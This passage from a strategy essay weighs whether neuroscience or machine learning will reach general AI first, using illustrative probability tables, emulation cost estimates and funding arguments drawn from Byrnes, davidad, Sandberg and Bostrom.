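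The slow progress with the roundworm also counts against copying without understanding, but less than it seems to. Lisa Thiergart, who took part in the discussion with davidad and Sandberg, pointed out that few people had worked on the worm, and with little money. Byrnes also acknowledged to a reader of *8 examples* that davidad had worked on emulating the worm and was still hopeful about emulating people.

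A reader of the discussion made a more basic objection to the argument from speed, which was that people care mostly about thinking that takes minutes or longer, and this may require slower changes such as the strengthening of synapses. Davidad had reportedly said that an emulation might resemble the patient HM, who was unable to form new memories, if its makers hadn't worked out how synapses change. Such an emulation would lack one of the main abilities people hope to get from the brain. Adding that ability would require knowing the brain's learning rules, which AI developers could use as well.

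A reader who replied to Byrnes proposed a way to avoid the cellular detail altogether. Researchers would surround a mouse with cameras and sensors and train a neural network to make a simulated mouse behave like the real one. A second network would then learn to predict the first one's weights from brain scans. In principle, this form of distillation requires no neuroscience, although the reader thought some would help in designing the network.

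*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) objects that the more a project relies on machine learning to fill gaps, the less human the result becomes, because it is easier to find parts that work than the parts a person has. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then less and less like one as its non-human ways of learning took effect. Researchers would learn little from a distilled mouse about whether it had a mouse's motives, and the same method could make an AI system more capable without making it a faithful copy of anything.

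The essay claims more broadly that partial emulations will come long before whole ones, and that AI companies will use them. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron might help. Solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would therefore speed up AI without producing an emulated person. A single project could try to keep everything secret until the end, but the essay argues that this is implausible for such long and difficult research.

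The essay's author isn't a neuroscientist, and nobody has come close enough to emulation to test the claim. AI has taken little from neuroscience so far. The author says this is because neuroscience hasn't yet learned much that AI companies could use. That may be true, but it also means the past record can't confirm the prediction. The argument about order is stronger than this forecast. As long as some useful part of a brain is easier to reproduce than a whole person, AI developers will be able to use the research before emulation is ready.

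### How likely is a neuroscience-first order?

The case for understanding the brain first depends on three questions. Will current methods stall before they reach general AI? If they do, will machine learning researchers fail to find the missing piece before neuroscientists do? If they fail, can neuroscientists extract that piece from the brain? The table shows two sets of made-up probabilities, one for a sceptic about current AI and one for an optimist. Each probability assumes that the answers to the questions above it were yes.

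| | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods stall | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Machine learning doesn't find the missing piece first | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Neuroscience can extract it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Understanding the brain comes first** | **0.20** | **0.02** |
| Machine learning reaches general AI first | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| None of these methods succeeds | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that, once neuroscientists have the necessary knowledge, someone completes an emulation before anyone uses that knowledge to build AI. The probability that emulation comes first is then 0.02 for the sceptic and 0.002 for the optimist. The rest of the bold row, 0.18 or 0.018, is the probability that brain-based AI comes first. These figures exclude emulation without an understanding of the brain's algorithms, a separate route that would still have to beat machine learning.

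Disagreement about whether current methods will stall affects the result most. Lowering the probability of a stall from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts the chance of neuroscience coming first by a factor of four, while the disagreement about machine learning's next idea cuts it by a factor of 2.5. Complete confidence in neuroscience would only double either result. AI progress is therefore at least as informative as brain maps about whether neuroscience will come first.

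AI research at Anthropic has accelerated, which makes an early stall look less likely. But the evidence for this comes mostly from well-defined tasks, and models still need far more data than people to learn new skills. This evidence rules out neither the sceptic's 0.8 nor the optimist's 0.2, although 0.8 now seems hard to defend.

The three answers also depend on one another. If current methods stall, the missing piece is probably hard to find, which makes it less likely that machine learning finds it quickly. It may be hard for neuroscientists too. Suppose the piece is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, machine learning misses it 20% of the time, and neuroscience can extract it 80% of the time. If it is hard, these figures are reversed. Each averages 50%, as in the sceptic's column, but the chance that machine learning misses it and neuroscience finds it is only

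0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

Multiplying the averages would have given 0.25. With an 80% chance of a stall, the sceptic's result falls from 0.20 to about 0.13.

What AI is missing might be very hard to invent but fairly easy to recognise in a brain with the right instruments. Neuroscience would then have most to offer where machine learning fails. Byrnes seems closer to this view, since he thinks the brain's core algorithm is simple even though AI researchers haven't found it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, he discusses why brain-inspired methods might be the most plausible route to general AI.

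A stall would also give both neuroscientists and machine learning researchers more years to work. The machine learning researchers would have strong reason to look for new ideas, and very capable AI tools to help them. A long stall would therefore help neuroscience most if something also slowed the search for other methods.

### What could change the order?

#### A long slowdown of AI

A negotiated slowdown is the clearest way to do this, because it would hold AI back even if current methods could go all the way. Suppose a strict slowdown lasted for decades and raised the optimist's first two figures from 0.2 to 0.8. The chance of understanding the brain first would rise from 0.02 to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.32, with no improvement in neuroscience. If the optimist thought such a slowdown had a 10% chance of happening, the overall chance would be

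0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.05

Even an unlikely slowdown would therefore more than double the optimist's estimate. But a pause of two or three years would make little difference, because Wellcome's plan for mapping a mouse brain would take 10 to 15 years, and a human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons.

The rules on AI would affect whether neuroscience was more likely to lead to brain-like AI or to emulation. Many proposals for controlling AI focus on large training runs because data centres are easier to monitor than ideas. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AI could train on a single gaming card, a limit on large runs would not prevent it and would make it more likely than emulation. A ban on general AI built by any method would help emulation more, as long as governments didn't count an emulated person as AI and could enforce the ban for decades.

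#### Much more money for neuroscience

Current funding is small compared with what emulation would require. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a plan by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, to make his methods available across biology. The discussion of davidad's proposal put the cost of emulating a person at about $500 billion over 15 years, and the participants worked out the largest part of it:

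1. The brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. To make small details visible, researchers would swell the tissue to 11 times its size in each direction, giving about 1.9 cubic metres.
2. One microscope can image about 10^-14 cubic metres a second, so the whole volume would take 1.9 × 10^14 seconds of microscope time.
3. Finishing in ten years, or about 3 × 10^8 seconds, would require some 600,000 microscopes.
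4. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion.

Imaging with X-rays from particle accelerators could be much cheaper. By the same method of estimation, it would take 300 X-ray stations at $10 million each, or $3 billion, if engineers can make the imaging ten times faster. But X-rays can't easily distinguish the many membrane proteins that davidad considers important. The $3 billion figure therefore depends on researchers being able to infer those proteins from the shape of each cell, and they would need the slower microscopes to find out whether they can. With unlimited funding, davidad thought, his plan might produce emulated people before 2040.

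Private investors are putting money into brain-based AI instead. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Flourish is worth $2.5 billion and wants to build models that use much less power than language models. According to *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars*, the company also hopes to solve continual learning, and its neuroscientists and AI researchers are running biological experiments to find the basic algorithm of thought. If they find it, they will have a strong commercial reason to build AI with it rather than wait for emulation.

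Flourish's $500 million is a lot for neuroscience, but less than half of what Flapping Airplanes has raised. GV has backed both companies. More money for neuroscience wouldn't change the order much if its competitors got a similar increase.

Some kinds of progress also take more than money. Marblestone told Patel that Byrnes's synthesis of existing research fits badly with academic incentives, because it is speculative and it isn't obvious what experiment a graduate student should do next. A few well-funded groups could help with this kind of work without buying new microscopes.

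#### AI tools that help neuroscience more

AI could also change the order by speeding up neuroscience more than it speeds up AI research. Davidad ranked the steps of brain emulation by how soon AI could help. Tracing neurons came first, followed by modelling their activity, getting more information from each image, and designing microscopes. He thought planning and maintaining mass production would be hardest to automate.

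Sandberg expected AI assistants to help find errors in a simulation, the scan it was based on or the original experiment. But he worried that researchers might keep adjusting a model until it fitted their data without noticing that it lacked something important. An assistant that speeds up those adjustments could make that mistake easier.

Much of AI research happens on computers, but neuroscience also depends on slow laboratory work. If laboratory work takes three-quarters of a project's time, doing everything else instantly makes the project only a third faster. AI therefore seems likely to help AI research more than neuroscience, at least until robots can run laboratories. A tool that predicts brain activity well enough to replace many animal experiments would be an exception, but researchers would first need the recordings to train and test it.

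### What should funders support or delay?

If machine learning is likely to reach general AI first, funders don't need neuroscience to make AI more capable, but they might still want it to make AI safer. Marblestone and Payne argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* for mapping entire mammalian brains, because today's cubic-millimetre samples of cortex omit the deeper structures involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour. Maps of those circuits might help developers design better goals for AI systems than they get from asking people to rate a model's answers. They would have to arrive before the systems that need them, which is a reason to start early.

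If AI were based on the brain, the order of research within neuroscience would matter. Byrnes wants researchers to work out the hypothalamus and brainstem first, and the cortex as much later as possible. He fears that otherwise people will have an algorithm capable of general AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. He says that nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms are doing the opposite. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand, which makes the problem worse. His advice conflicts with the hopes of those who want neuroscience to make AI more data-efficient, because it would delay the discovery of the learning algorithm they want.

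He makes an exception for connectomics, because he expects a map of the cortex to reveal only a little about the learning algorithm. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, so a map would help much more there. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives this argument only a little weight, because any map good enough for emulation would also help people reproduce useful parts of the brain. But it suggests that a race to emulation might be worth trying in one situation, where Flourish or a rival has already discovered the brain's algorithms but has not yet finished a dangerous AI system. An emulation project would then have few dangerous secrets left to reveal.

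Byrnes and the advocates of copying the brain without understanding it agree that the first step is a human connectome, a map of the brain's wiring, so this is the obvious place to begin for funders who hope for emulation first. Byrnes thinks it is also the slowest and most expensive step. Next, he would fund research into what the circuits do, while the advocates of copying would fund measurements of how different types of neuron respond to signals.

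Bostrom was less sure that emulation first would be good. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of a later chapter of his book, people would probably understand emulations better than a new kind of AI, but human nature might not be a good model for something so powerful. AI might also still arrive after emulation, and the world would then have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one. He thought promoting emulation made more sense for someone who was pessimistic about people's ability to control AI, worried less about neuromorphic AI, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

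If general AI will complete neuroscience, some expensive work can wait. Correcting a mouse connectome by hand would make little sense if better software could soon do it for a fraction of the price. Schons gives reasons to pursue brain emulation that would hold even if general AI came first, such as running some mental health experiments on a computer before trying them on living subjects. A funder who wants emulation for such reasons could start now on the steps AI can speed up least, such as preserving tissue, imaging it and recording animals as they learn, and leave most of the neuron tracing until it is cheaper.
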